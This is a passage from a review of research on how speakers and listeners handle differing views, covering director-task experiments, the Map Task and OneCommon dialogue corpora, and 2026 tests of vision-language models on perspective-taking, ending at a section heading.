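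Size words are better evidence of leakage than colour words, because people seldom call something small unless they are comparing it with something else. In the second experiment, speakers without a task mentioned colour contrasts 45 to 49% of the time but size contrasts only 15 to 17% of the time, which is much closer to the 10% in the 2006 study.

Every listener in both experiments found all forty targets. The figures that the listener could see all had different shapes, so the extra word slowed the listener a little at most. Leakage matters when the hidden object is a secret, or when the listener can see another object that the extra word fits better.

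### Allowing for objects that only the listener sees

An extra adjective can be a sensible precaution when the listener sees more than the speaker. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether speakers add one. In their first experiment, 83 pairs of ordinary participants played an online game with a nine-cell grid. The speaker saw one object highlighted and typed a message so that the listener could click on it. Each object had one of four shapes, four colours and four textures, which made 64 different objects. Speakers could not describe an object by its place in the grid.

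On half of the 24 trials, curtains hid two cells from the speaker but not from the listener, and at least one of these cells held an object. Hawkins and colleagues also varied whether the speaker could see another object of the same shape as the target. They varied the number of objects from trial to trial so that speakers could not learn how many to expect behind the curtains.

The curtains made speakers more specific. When the target was the only star in the speaker's view, "the star" was enough to distinguish it from the other visible objects, but speakers used 1.25 more words on average with curtains than without them. A second visible object of the same shape added only 0.56 words when there were no curtains. Speakers named the shape about 99% of the time with or without curtains. The curtains made them somewhat more likely to add the colour and much more likely to add the texture, which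 people otherwise tend to leave out.

This finding differs from leakage, though the descriptions can look the same. A speaker who says "the small blue triangle" might be revealing a similar object that only the speaker can see in one experiment, and allowing for one that only the listener can see in the other. A speaker who always gives such detail would seem egocentric to Damen and colleagues and considerate to Hawkins and colleagues. But habit can't explain the effect of the curtains, because the same speakers described objects with and without them.

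The experiment does not show that the precaution helped. Listeners chose the wrong object on only 2.5% of trials, with no significant difference between conditions. No object behind a curtain had the same shape as the target, so whenever the shape alone identified the target for the speaker, it would also have done so for the listener, though speakers could not have known this.

Neither partner followed a script, so the wording shows what people do spontaneously, but the setting made caution unusually easy. If a hidden object is equally likely to be any of the 64, it fits "the star" one time in four, "the blue star" one time in 16, and a description with all three features one time in 64. Two extra words remove nearly all the risk. In a kitchen or a workshop, objects differ in countless ways, and the speaker can't tell which difference will matter. The curtains also reminded speakers on every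 trial that the listener saw something else, whereas a speaker who doesn't realise that a cupboard door blocks their view has no reason to add detail.

In this experiment, speakers took the listener's possible view into account almost completely. Hawkins and colleagues estimated a weight near 1, well above the 0.33 that was best in their simulation. They suspect the task was too easy for the effort of perspective-taking to matter.

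### Scripted and natural instructions

For their second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues used the harder director task from 2003, which had sixteen slots and included a cassette and a roll of tape. They had 116 pairs play it online, a much larger sample than in Hawkins and Goodman's earlier study. Curtains hid five slots from the director. In one group, the original wording appeared automatically in the director's chat box on the critical trials and about half of the others. In the other group, directors wrote every instruction themselves.

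Listeners tried to move the private object on 51% of critical trials with the scripted wording and on 20% with the directors' own wording. Mouse movements showed a similar difference. With the scripted wording, listeners held the pointer over a private object that fitted the instruction longer than over an unrelated object in the same place. With the directors' own wording there was no such difference, so these listeners do not seem to have been drawn to the private object as often as the others and then corrected themselves.

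The directors' own instructions were about half a word longer, but length is a crude measure of specificity, since "Pyrex glass" can be more specific than "large measuring glass". Hawkins and colleagues therefore had people rate how well 122 descriptions fitted the two objects. The scripted descriptions fitted the private object at least as well as the intended one, while the directors' own fitted the intended one much better. As in Hawkins and Goodman's study, listeners made fewer errors when the description fitted the intended object better relative to the private one. The correlation here was −0.81.

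A scripted director who says "the tape" despite the covers is thus less informative than most people would be, and a listener who expects ordinary care from the speaker is likely to misunderstand. The 30% error rate from 2003 is therefore a poor estimate of how often people misunderstand speakers who choose their own words. Hawkins and colleagues still defend scripts as a way to control exactly what listeners hear.

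But brief wording does not cause errors by itself. In a pilot study with the simpler grid, an assistant deliberately said just "circle" when both partners could see one circle and only the listener could see another. Listeners almost never chose the circle that only they could see. The director task had more objects and more covers, and the objects only the listener could see sometimes fitted the words better than the intended ones, as with the candles. Under-informative wording seems to cause the most errors when the scene is already hard to keep track of.

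The 51% may also be too high. Directors in the scripted group could write some of the less important instructions themselves, and these were often very specific, such as "the red over ear headphones" when there was only one pair. After a few such messages, a listener could reasonably assume that a bare "the tape" was just as precise. Some participants may have misunderstood the curtains, which were only drawings on a screen, although both groups saw the same ones.

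Across both groups, listeners' error rate fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues' model predicts this improvement, but both partners also learned of each mistake and had to try again, so listeners may have become more careful about the curtains regardless of what they thought of the speaker.

When speakers chose their own words, listeners still made errors 20% of the time, mostly on three of the eight sets of objects. Speakers often tried to be clear, but they could only guess which details the listener would need. For example, a speaker might write "the clear audio cassette tape" despite seeing only one object that could be called a tape. The added detail helped because the private object was a roll of sticky tape. In the hairbrush set, the intended and private brushes were so alike that almost no added detail told them apart.

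### Whose left the speaker uses

If the partners see the same objects from different sides, the speaker does not have to guess which objects the listener sees. The speaker can see where the listener is and work out what is on the listener's left. The question is whether speakers make this effort or leave the listener to adjust for the difference in viewpoint.

In 1993 the psychologist Michael Schober compared speakers who had a real partner with speakers who only imagined one. Later researchers disagree about what he found. Loy (2023) writes in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* that speakers took the listener's viewpoint more often with a real partner. Others cite the experiment as showing that speakers relied less on their own viewpoint when the listener could not reply, which would mean that they adapted more to an imagined partner. The second account fits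 better with later studies that Loy describes, in which speakers used the listener's viewpoint more when the listener could not give feedback or had weaker spatial abilities.

Such results make sense if partners try to keep their combined effort low, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed. A speaker can start with their own left and rely on the listener to clear up any doubt by asking "My left or yours?" If the listener can't ask, a mistake will go uncorrected, so the speaker has good reason to put in more effort.

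The angle between the partners may also matter. Schober (1995), in *Speakers, addressees, and frames of reference*, concluded that speaking from any viewpoint other than one's own is difficult, however far apart the two viewpoints are. But *The conversational partner's perspective affects spatial memory and descriptions* found that the angle affected what speakers chose to say. Its directors memorised an arrangement of objects and then described it to a matcher whose viewpoint differed from theirs by 90, 135 or 180 degrees. They used the matcher's viewpoint more at 90 degrees and their own more at 135.

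Geometry may explain why 135 degrees is awkward. At 90 degrees, the speaker's left is straight ahead of the listener or directly behind her, and at 180 degrees it is her right, so the speaker can swap one word for another. At 135 degrees, the speaker's left falls halfway between two of the listener's main directions, so no single word replaces it.

Directors who knew the matcher's viewpoint while memorising the objects also prepared for it. When they later drew the arrangement, they tended to turn the drawing towards the matcher's side. Directors who did not know the viewpoint remembered the objects from their own side. A speaker who learns the listener's position only at the last moment therefore has more to work out while talking.

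A speaker who takes the listener's viewpoint may still be misunderstood if they say just "left" instead of "your left". The speaker means the listener's left, but a listener who is also taking the other person's viewpoint may think it means the speaker's.

People who give instructions to a machine have less information about their partner. Loy's study included computer partners, and according to its title, perspective-taking depends on how sophisticated people believe their partner to be. This suggests that someone might say "your left" to a robot that seems simple and just "left" to one that seems clever, even if both interpret the word in the same way. A robot across a table adds another difficulty because it has a body. Its shape may suggest a front and a left side, but its cameras may be elsewhere, so a speaker who tries to take the robot's viewpoint could still adopt the wrong one.

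## Recorded dialogues between people with different maps or views

In the director task, the listener acts on one instruction at a time, and the experimenters choose objects likely to cause a mistake. Partners in ordinary work can keep talking until they think they agree. Several collections of unscripted, recorded dialogues show how well this works when partners have different maps or views.

### Two maps of the same place

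The best known of these collections is the Map Task, which the Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) in Scotland recorded with 64 students at the University of Glasgow. Anne Anderson and colleagues presented it in *The HCRC map task corpus* (1991). Two students sat facing each other, each with a map that the other could not see. One student, the giver, had a map with a route on it and helped the other, the follower, draw that route on theirs. Half of the students could see their partner's face, and a small barrier hid it from the rest. According to HCRC, the experimenters told the students that the maps differed but not how. Each student took part four times, twice in each role, which produced 128 dialogues. Each of the 16 pairs of maps was used in eight dialogues.

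The landmarks on the maps are small drawings with names, such as a parked van. About half are the same on both maps. The others differ in one of three ways:

- Ten landmarks have a different name on each map, such as "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs", but the same drawing and position.
- 99 landmarks are on one map only.
- 16 landmarks, one for each pair of maps, appear twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's.

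The giver's map shows two copies of each doubled landmark, and the follower's map shows only the one farther from the route. A giver who uses the landmark to describe the route is therefore likely to mean the copy that the follower lacks. The follower is in the same position as a listener who hears "the largest block" but cannot see the largest one. In both cases, the only object in the listener's view that fits the words is the wrong one.

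### What each partner took the words to mean

The original annotations of the Map Task labelled landmarks by name, so the giver's two parked vans had the same label. This made it hard to tell whether the partners were thinking of the same van. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) gave each copy its own label. For 13,077 referring expressions, they separately recorded which landmark the speaker (giver or follower) meant and which one the listener took it to be.

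Each expression is *aligned* if both partners have the same landmark in mind, *misunderstood* if the listener has settled on a different one, or *pending* if the listener has not settled on any. An expression may be pending, for example, because the speaker was only asking "Do you have a parked van?" or because the listener replied "I don't have that". If a landmark is missing from the listener's map but the listener works out where it would be, the expression counts as aligned.

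Overall, 72.1% of the expressions were aligned, 26.0% were pending and 1.8% were misunderstood. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) also counted the pending expressions for each type of landmark in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often listeners chose the wrong landmark when they settled on one.

| Landmark | Expressions | Pending | Misunderstood | Wrong landmark, if the listener settled on one |
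|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on both maps | 8,330 | 11% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Different names | 914 | 17% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| On one map only | 2,877 | 63% | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 51% | 12.0% | 24.5% |

Doubled landmarks account for only 7.3% of the expressions but 48% of the misunderstandings. The difference between the last two rows is consistent with what the listener can see. A listener whose map lacks the landmark usually finds nothing that fits and can say so, but the words seem clear to a listener who has one copy of a doubled landmark. When listeners chose a wrong landmark in place of one missing from a map, the most common reason was a similar name. For example, they confused "slate mountain" with "white mountain" and took "rock fall" to mean some stones.

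Misunderstandings of doubled landmarks were more common when the giver was speaking (13.9%) than when the follower was (8.4%). The giver more often needs to talk about the copy near the route, which the follower doesn't have. The difference is still a little surprising, because the giver can see both copies and so has a reason to say which one they mean, while the follower sees only one.

The overall rate also depends on how different names for the same landmark are counted. For example, the giver may say "the old mill" when the landmark is labelled "mill wheel" on the follower's map. Li and colleagues first counted such cases as misunderstandings, which gave a rate of 7.1%. They then reclassified them as aligned, because partners usually worked out quickly that they were talking about the same place.

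### The vast meadow

One dialogue shows how a misunderstanding about a landmark that appears twice on one map can start and end while the underlying problem remains. The giver's map has two vast meadows, one low on the page and one higher up, but the follower's map has only the upper one.

The giver first mentions "a meadow", meaning the lower one. The follower responds with "a vast meadow", apparently as a question, and the giver confirms by repeating the words. The follower now thinks of the upper meadow, the only one on their map. The partners have different meadows in mind, even though they have used identical words and the follower has checked with the giver.

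The follower then says that the meadow is "up just below the blacksmiths and carpenters", which fits only the upper meadow. In Li and colleagues' annotation, the giver now switches to the upper meadow too, so the partners agree. They talk about an empty area halfway up the page, and the follower mentions the meadow once more. The giver starts an instruction, breaks off and tells the follower to go around a bay instead.

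About twenty utterances later, the giver says "just below i've got a vast meadow there", again meaning the lower one. The follower cannot place it and asks where to stop the line.

The follower's question did not prevent the misunderstanding, because it repeated a name that fitted both meadows. The detail that helped was a location the follower volunteered. But neither partner mentioned that the giver had two meadows, so the name could cause the same trouble again. It is also unclear whether the giver switched to the upper meadow, because the giver never said so and may have given up on the meadow for a while. If so, the misunderstanding lasted longer than the annotation indicates.

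### Agreements that come undone

To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues grouped all the mentions of each landmark name in a dialogue into a *chain*. The 1,665 chains averaged about seven mentions each. In one chain out of five, the partners never reached agreement, often because they stopped using the landmark.

Agreement usually becomes more common as partners talk. *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) covers 46 of the dialogues, selected because they had data on where both people looked. In these, 30% of first mentions were aligned, rising to 59% of second mentions and 85% from the fourth mention on. Speakers also looked at their partner slightly more when an expression was not aligned. The difference was only about three percentage points and was no longer statistically reliable once the analysis allowed for the same people appearing in several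 dialogues, so a glance is weak evidence of whether a partner has understood.

Zhu and colleagues found that partners lost an agreement in 38.9% of the chains about doubled landmarks, compared with 9.9% of the chains about landmarks that were the same on both maps. An agreement counted as lost when a later mention was pending or misunderstood after an earlier one had been aligned. Chain length does not explain the difference, because the chains about identical landmarks were slightly longer on average and so gave partners more chances to lose an agreement. At least one misunderstanding occurred in 37.0% of the chains about doubled landmarks, compared with 0.9% of those about identical ones.

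One possible explanation is that people often notice their partner means another meadow and change their minds without saying so, which could leave the agreement weak. Zhu and colleagues tested this by looking for aligned expressions where someone's interpretation had changed since the previous mention, but nobody had checked or clarified anything within three utterances. They found only 15 in the whole collection. There may have been more, since a silent change leaves little trace in a transcript. But when the transcripts do show a change, a question or clarification nearly always accompanies it.

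Zhu and colleagues conclude that repairs work, but new mentions bring the ambiguity back. Their definition of a chain suggests a more specific reason, since a chain follows a name and a doubled landmark gives two places the same name. In the meadow dialogue, the partners may still have agreed about the upper meadow when the giver moved on to the lower one. Mills and Redeker (2023) note that partners who describe the same things repeatedly tend to settle on the same expressions. With a doubled landmark, this habit can hide the problem, because the partners use the same name for different places. The giver could prevent this by saying early on, "I have two vast meadows."

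### How reliable the counts are

Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 annotate the 13,077 expressions, then checked 504 expressions from three dialogues against one author's judgements. GPT-5 had made no mistakes on 94.4% of them. That is a good result, but the 5.6% error rate is still three times the overall rate of misunderstanding, 1.8%, so the true rate of misunderstanding could easily be somewhat higher or lower.

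The contrast between doubled and identical landmarks is more reliable, because random errors would be unlikely to make one rate sixty times the other. But GPT-5 had information about which landmarks appeared twice, so it may have been more likely to identify misunderstandings involving them.

GPT-5 could also see both maps, unlike either partner. Li and colleagues suspect that this made it overestimate how much each partner knew. In one dialogue, it missed a confusion that lasted nearly half the conversation, after the giver mistook the end of the route for the start. In later tests reported in *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026), seeing the maps also made some smaller models more likely to classify the partners as agreeing. The transcripts leave out tone of voice, so "mmhmm" looks the same whether it expresses agreement or doubt. So there may well be more silent misunderstandings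 than the annotations show.

### Overlapping views of a field of dots

OneCommon, the collection of dialogues from Udagawa and Aizawa's dot game, tests words such as "large" and "dark", whereas the Map Task mostly tests names. The dots vary continuously in size and shade of grey, so no natural boundary separates large dots from small ones. Each player sees seven dots, and the partner also sees four to six of them. The players were online workers who had up to six minutes to chat and earned a bonus if they both chose the same dot. Each could choose only once, and not within the first minute.

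If two players simply agree to choose "the largest dot", they pick the same one only when the largest dot in either view is one they share. If each player sees seven dots and they share four, there are ten different dots in all, so the chance of a match is 4/10. With *k* shared dots, the chance is *k*/(14 − *k*), as long as the sizes are random and no two dots tie. The same is true of "the darkest dot".

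| Dots in both views | Chance that "the largest dot" is the same for both | Pairs who chose the same dot after talking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 66% |
| 5 | 56% | 77% |
| 6 | 75% | 87% |

By talking, pairs avoided nearly half the failures that this simple rule would produce. About a third of the pairs who shared four dots still chose different ones. Overall, 5,191 of the 6,760 games (77%) succeeded. Zhu and colleagues report a 56% failure rate for the same collection, which cannot be right if the original counts are correct. The discrepancy also casts doubt on their finding that failed games were longer and contained more hedging, because that comparison depends on knowing which games failed.

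In *An Annotated Corpus of Reference Resolution for Interpreting Common Grounding*, Udagawa and Aizawa (2019) studied how players reached agreement. For most of the expressions, they had at least three people judge which dots in the speaker's view the expression referred to. The study used only successful games, but these still contain misunderstandings. In one, a player reports "three smaller circles almost in a line". The partner replies "I think I see it" and asks whether the left one is the largest, but they are looking at different groups of dots. "Smaller" does not specify what the circles are smaller than, and another group in the partner's view fitted the description well enough. The partner's question is a sensible but weak test, because a wrong group of three would pass by chance about one time in three.

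In another game, a player describes five "larger dots close together" and says that the one at the bottom left is the largest and darkest. The partner can see only three that "could be part of that". If the largest of the five is one of the two the partner can't see, "the largest" will mean a different dot to the partner. By mentioning the number, the partner lets the first player know that part of the group may be out of view.

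Descriptions of shade cause similar trouble. One player accepted a description but added that the small dot was "medium dark, not completely black". The judges' answers show that common colour words cover widely overlapping ranges of shade, so players used different words for the same grey. A partner who takes "black" literally may therefore reject the right dot.

Players could often avoid these problems by comparing only dots that they had both found. In the game where one player reported three dots in a line, the partner could not see them and described a large dot below a smaller, darker one. The first player asked whether the larger dot was slightly to the left. The partner said it was and suggested choosing "the larger one". This now meant the larger of those two dots, so the size of any dot that only one player could see no longer mattered. This approach works as long as both players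 have found the same pair, which the question about position helped to confirm.

### When the dots move

Agreements can also become outdated because the scene changes. In a version of the game from *Maintaining Common Ground in Dynamic Environments* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2021), the dots move before each choice. If both players choose the same dot, their views shift and another round begins, up to a maximum of five. If they choose different dots, the game ends. The 5,617 recorded games include many cases where a dot the players had agreed on later left one or both views.

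| Dots in both views | Success in the first round | Later rounds, if the last chosen dot is still in both views | Later rounds, if it has left at least one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 97% | 88% |
| 6 | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Players who saw moving dots did better in the first round than players of the original game, particularly when they shared only four dots. Movement gives players something else to describe, and a dot that "moves northwest" is easier to tell apart from its neighbours than one that is merely dark. About a third of the utterances in a sample of fairly successful games described a movement.

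When the last chosen dot stayed in view, players could agree to pick it again, and they almost always succeeded. When it went out of view, they still did better than in the first round. Udagawa and Aizawa take this to mean that players used their earlier agreement to find a new dot. One player, for instance, had lost a light dot but could still see the darker one that had been on its left. The explanation is plausible, but some of the improvement could also come from the selection of pairs, since those who reached later rounds had already succeeded at least once and were probably better at the game to begin with.

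A player who lost a dot could see that it was gone and say "I lost the last one", but the follower in the Map Task's meadow dialogue had no way of noticing that the giver had started to talk about another meadow.

### Three side views and one builder

*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) describes a task in which three directors each see a picture of a different side of a structure made of large Lego blocks.

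In a task designed by Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, three directors each see a picture of one side of a block structure but are not told which side it is. A fourth person, the builder, sees none of the pictures but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The directors tell the builder what to do, and the task ends when all three agree that the structure matches their pictures.

The directors' pictures differ in much the same way as the views of people around a table. A block at the left edge of one picture may be at the right edge of another or hidden behind other blocks. But the directors can point, and everyone can watch the builder. If the builder puts a block in the wrong place, the director who asked for it can see the mistake immediately.

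Nine of the ten annotated groups built a correct structure, taking seven minutes on average. The tenth failed after 54 minutes and about 1,400 utterances, compared with an average of 190 utterances in the other groups. Ten groups are too few to estimate how often people fail at this task, but the tenth shows that people can talk a lot without reaching agreement. Long discussions may also be a sign that something has gone wrong.

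### Why fewer mistakes last in conversation

Listeners in the director task chose the wrong object on about a fifth of the critical trials even when speakers used their own words. This rate is not directly comparable to the 1.8% in the Map Task, because every critical trial in the director task includes a tempting wrong object, whereas nearly two-thirds of the expressions in the Map Task refer to landmarks that are the same on both maps. A fairer comparison is with doubled landmarks, where listeners who settled on a landmark chose the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Even this comparison is rough, because the follower in the Map Task lacks the intended object, while the listener in the director task can see it.

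In the experiments, a mistake also counts as soon as the listener acts, whereas in conversation the partners can still correct it. The follower in the meadow dialogue did so, perhaps without realising it, by adding a location. As partners keep describing a route, each new detail may reveal a mismatch.

People in the Map Task also looked for differences before relying on a landmark. About one expression in eight served only to ask or say whether a landmark was on someone's map. The experimenters had told them that the maps differed, so they had good reason to check. Partners who assume that they see the same things may check less.

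How partners signal trouble affects what they say next. In *Running Repairs*, Healey, Mills and colleagues (2018) altered chat messages between people describing positions in a maze to each other. They sometimes replaced a specific question, such as "on the left?", with a vague one, such as "what?", and found that this made people switch quickly to more abstract descriptions. A specific question shows which part of a description is in doubt, while "what?" suggests that the whole description has failed. Neither kind of question can help when the listener has no doubts and so doesn't ask.

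### What success rates leave out

A pair can succeed at a task despite misunderstanding each other along the way. The usual measure of success in the Map Task is the number of one-centimetre squares between the giver's route and the follower's. A follower who has the wrong meadow in mind may still draw the right line if the next instruction is to go around the bay, and one who understands every landmark may still draw badly.

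The final choice in OneCommon is a more direct test, because it shows whether both players ended up with the same dot. But players who fail may have misunderstood each other, or they may have run out of ideas and guessed. Udagawa and Aizawa had two people read 100 games and predict a player's choice from the conversation and that player's view. The readers were right 91% of the time for the 76 successful games and 82.5% overall, so they were right only slightly more than half the time for the 24 failures. In many of the failed games, the conversation may therefore never have clearly identified a dot, even to someone with the player's view. In a silent misunderstanding, each player would instead be confident about a different dot.

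The Lego task is designed to separate agreement from success. The three directors decide when they are finished, but the group fails if the structure doesn't match the original pictures, even if all three approved it and were sure it was right.

Researchers need to know what both people had in mind at each mention to find misunderstandings that partners later correct or that happen not to affect the result. Li and colleagues' annotations provide this for the Map Task, as far as GPT-5 could infer it from a transcript. The annotations of OneCommon record only what the speaker meant. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky are working on a version that covers both players, which would let researchers count how often "the largest" or "the dark one" meant different dots to the two of them.

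## Tests of vision-language models that follow a partner's instructions

In the Map Task, a partner's next remark often exposed a misunderstanding. Tests of vision-language models, AI systems that take images as well as text, seldom include such a follow-up remark. The models receive a picture and an instruction and must choose an object at once, like a listener in the director task. Three studies from 2026 gave models versions of the director task. Some models made egocentric choices on every trial and others on almost none. For some models, a small change to the prompt accounted for most of the difference.

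A model that picks a block the director cannot see may have gone wrong in different ways:

- It may not have worked out that the partition hides the block from the director.
- It may have worked this out but not used it when choosing a block.
- It may have taken the request to be about its own view, so that "the largest block" meant the largest one in the picture.

Better vision helps when a model misjudges the director's line of sight, but the model needs clearer wording when it misinterprets the request.

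### How often a hidden object misleads a model

For *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 8,000 sixteen-cell grids in which some cells had opaque backs. A director standing behind the grid asked for an object, and the model answered with a cell, such as "C2". On some trials, a second object fitting the description sat in a cell that the director could not see into. They tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, two of which, o4-mini and o3, reason step by step before they answer.

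Each cell in the table gives the estimated share of correct choices, first without a hidden rival and then with one. All the requests were from the director's point of view.

| Model | Plain description ("the red book") | Size word ("the smallest star") | Position word ("the leftmost star") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74% / 14% | 72% / 28% | 10% / 8% |
| GPT-4o | 42% / 17% | 79% / 28% | 45% / 13% |
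| o4-mini | 90% / 60% | 97% / 51% | 66% / 17% |
| o3 | 96% / 72% | 99% / 54% | 97% / 37% |

Without a hidden rival (an object that fits the request but that the partner giving it can't see), o3 was almost always right. With one, it was right only about half the time on size words and 37% of the time on position words. For both o3 and o4-mini, the rival reduced accuracy more when the request contained a size or position word than when it was a plain description. People show a similar pattern, since they are most tempted by an object only they can see when it fits the words better than the intended one.

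In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on twelve scenes. Each scene had three coloured, lettered blocks and a partition that hid one of them from a director across the table. The director asked for the largest or smallest block. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models moved the correct block in 12.0% of cases and made the egocentric choice in 77.8%. Human listeners in the original director task reached for the wrong object on about a fifth of the critical trials.

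Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. When Zhang and colleagues retested seven models with a fourth block, the results changed little, so the errors do not seem to come from having too many objects to track.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models with people. They subtracted each model's score for moving the right block from its score for reporting what the director could see. The models' average gap was 0.59, compared with about 0.44 for adults and 0.72 for children aged seven to nine, so they describe the models as more like children. But a model can also have a small gap because it does badly on both tasks. Kimi K2.6 reported the director's view correctly in only five scenes and never moved the right block, so its gap was 0.42, close to that of adults.

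### Mistakes about what the director can see

Misjudging the director's line of sight explains only some of the wrong choices. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models just to list the blocks the director could see, they got the whole list right 71.3% of the time. That figure may slightly understate their ability, because they had to answer with colour words and tended to call blue blocks cyan.

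The models could also find the largest block and follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues removed the partition for seven of the models, and all seven chose the right block in every scene. They did almost as well when the partition stayed but the director moved to the model's side of the table. However, a model that never considered the director would have scored just as well on these controls, because the correct block was now also the largest or smallest in the model's own view.

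Prunty and colleagues replaced the pictures with a text version of the grid that listed each cell's contents and marked any cell hidden from the director as "BLOCKED". Average accuracy still fell from 95% to 42% when there was a hidden rival. With pictures it fell from 74% to 29%, so poor vision lowered scores overall but did not cause the drop.

The wording of these requests is also unlikely to explain the models' errors. The director asked for "the smallest star from my point of view". Prunty and colleagues print two versions of the background instructions. One told the model that the director had never seen the grid before, and the other told it that the director wanted an item they themselves could see. So the older models probably had trouble using the director's view even when the request clearly called for it. But the researchers never asked the models which objects the director could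 see, so the study cannot show that the models had worked this out.

Newer models can usually work out which blocks the director sees. In the main scenes of Guo and colleagues, the partition always hid the largest cube from the director. Six GPT models and the open model Qwen3.8-27B listed the director's visible blocks correctly in 88 to 97% of replies. Muse Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, did so in only 65%. It chose the hidden block in 163 of 800 replies. In 160 of these, it applied the right rule, but its written reasoning wrongly included that block among those the director could see.

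### Asking first what the director sees

A model that can report the director's view but ignores it when it acts might do better if asked for the report first. Zhang and colleagues used a single prompt to ask which blocks the director could see and then which block to move. Correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct out of 12, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from 0 to 10.

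Other models gained little or nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 reported the director's view correctly in eight scenes but moved the right block in only two. GPT-5.4 still never moved the right block. It described the director's view correctly in ten scenes when that was the only question, but in only three when the request to move a block followed. Most of its failures in the combined prompt therefore followed an incorrect description of the director's view.

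Tests with written stories support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues cite SimpleToM, a benchmark about what story characters know, in which models predicted a character's behaviour 30 to 33 percentage points more accurately when the prompt included the models' own earlier answer about what the character was aware of.

In Guo and colleagues' scenes, however, first asking which blocks the director could see made most models perform worse. They compared two prompts, only one of which included this question. Both explained when the director can see a block and ended with the instruction "move the largest block" and the question "Which number will you move?" The prompts were otherwise identical, so any consistent difference between the two sets of replies must come from the added question. Each model answered each prompt five times for every scene, which gave 800 replies per prompt.

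The table gives the share of replies that chose the hidden block. The last column gives the share when a sentence about what the director knows is added, as explained later in this section.

| Model | Without the question | With the question | With the question and the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
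| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 0.3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |

Adding the question to the prompt raised the rate at which models chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 points for the six GPT models that answered both prompts, and by 17 for Qwen. The rise was smallest for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, and was at least 41 points for the four cheaper models. Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer showed no clear change. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of these GPT models, answered only the prompt with the question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

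Further pairs of prompts narrowed down the cause:

- **Any first question.** Asking how many blocks were on the table, instead of which ones the director could see, raised hidden-block choices by at most 5.4 points on the five GPT models that answered it.
- **The information itself.** Four models received a list of the blocks the director could see and did not have to work it out. Hidden-block choices rose only for GPT-6 Sol, by 21 points, and fell for Qwen.
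- **The order.** On three GPT models, the question still raised hidden-block choices when it came after the request (by 19 to 63 points) or in an earlier turn of the conversation (by 28 to 95).

So the effect comes mainly from being asked about the director's view, and the answer need not come just before the choice.

### What the models took the request to mean

Guo and colleagues think the visibility question changes how a model interprets the request. To test this, they kept the scene and the visibility question but changed the final question to ask which block the director *meant* by "the largest block". The visibility question then raised hidden-block choices by no more than 3.6 points. If it had only made the hidden block more salient, the model should have chosen that block more often here too.

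Small changes to the wording of the request to move a block had large effects. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced how often all six GPT models chose the hidden block, by 12 to 76 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 91% to 15%. Asking "Which number is on the block that you will move?" raised the rate for four of the six, and GPT-5.5's rose from 14% to 45%. The wording should not change which block the director wants moved. The models seem to have relied more on their own view when the question mentioned their own action, and more on the director's view when it mentioned the director.

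Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning supports this. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify each piece of reasoning by the rule it used to pick a block. Two people who did not know the hypotheses agreed with its classifications on 36 and 34 of 36 samples. Qwen looked for the largest block in its own view in 39% of its replies after the visibility question, and in 12% without it. In one case it wrote that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks".

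| Qwen's reasoning when it chose the hidden block | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| The director can see the block | 114 | 16 |
| The director cannot see the block | 2 | 318 |
| Not stated | 83 | 0 |
| Total, out of 800 replies | 199 | 334 |

The question nearly eliminated Qwen's mistakes about the director's line of sight, but it also made Qwen pick the block much more often after writing that the director could not see it. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. The GPT models did not show their reasoning, so the only evidence for them is their choices.

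A model might also choose a block hidden from the director because the director could still know it is there, for example from having seen it earlier. The basic prompt did not rule this out, so Guo and colleagues asked some models which blocks the director *knew* were on the table. GPT-5.6 Terra's hidden-block choices fell from 92% to 6%, so this explanation remains possible for Terra. But GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna still chose the hidden block in 36 to 47% of the replies in which they had just left it off the list of blocks the director knew about.

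Guo and colleagues suggest that the models follow a conversational convention. In a 1991 survey experiment, people answered a question about their relationship, then one about their life as a whole. When an introduction had presented the two questions together, people answered the second as if it excluded their relationship, presumably because nobody asks for the same information twice. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view instead. This would explain why the effect nearly vanishes when the final question is also about the director. It is still a conjecture, and it does not explain why a plain statement of the visible blocks misled GPT-6 Sol.

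### Stating what the director knows

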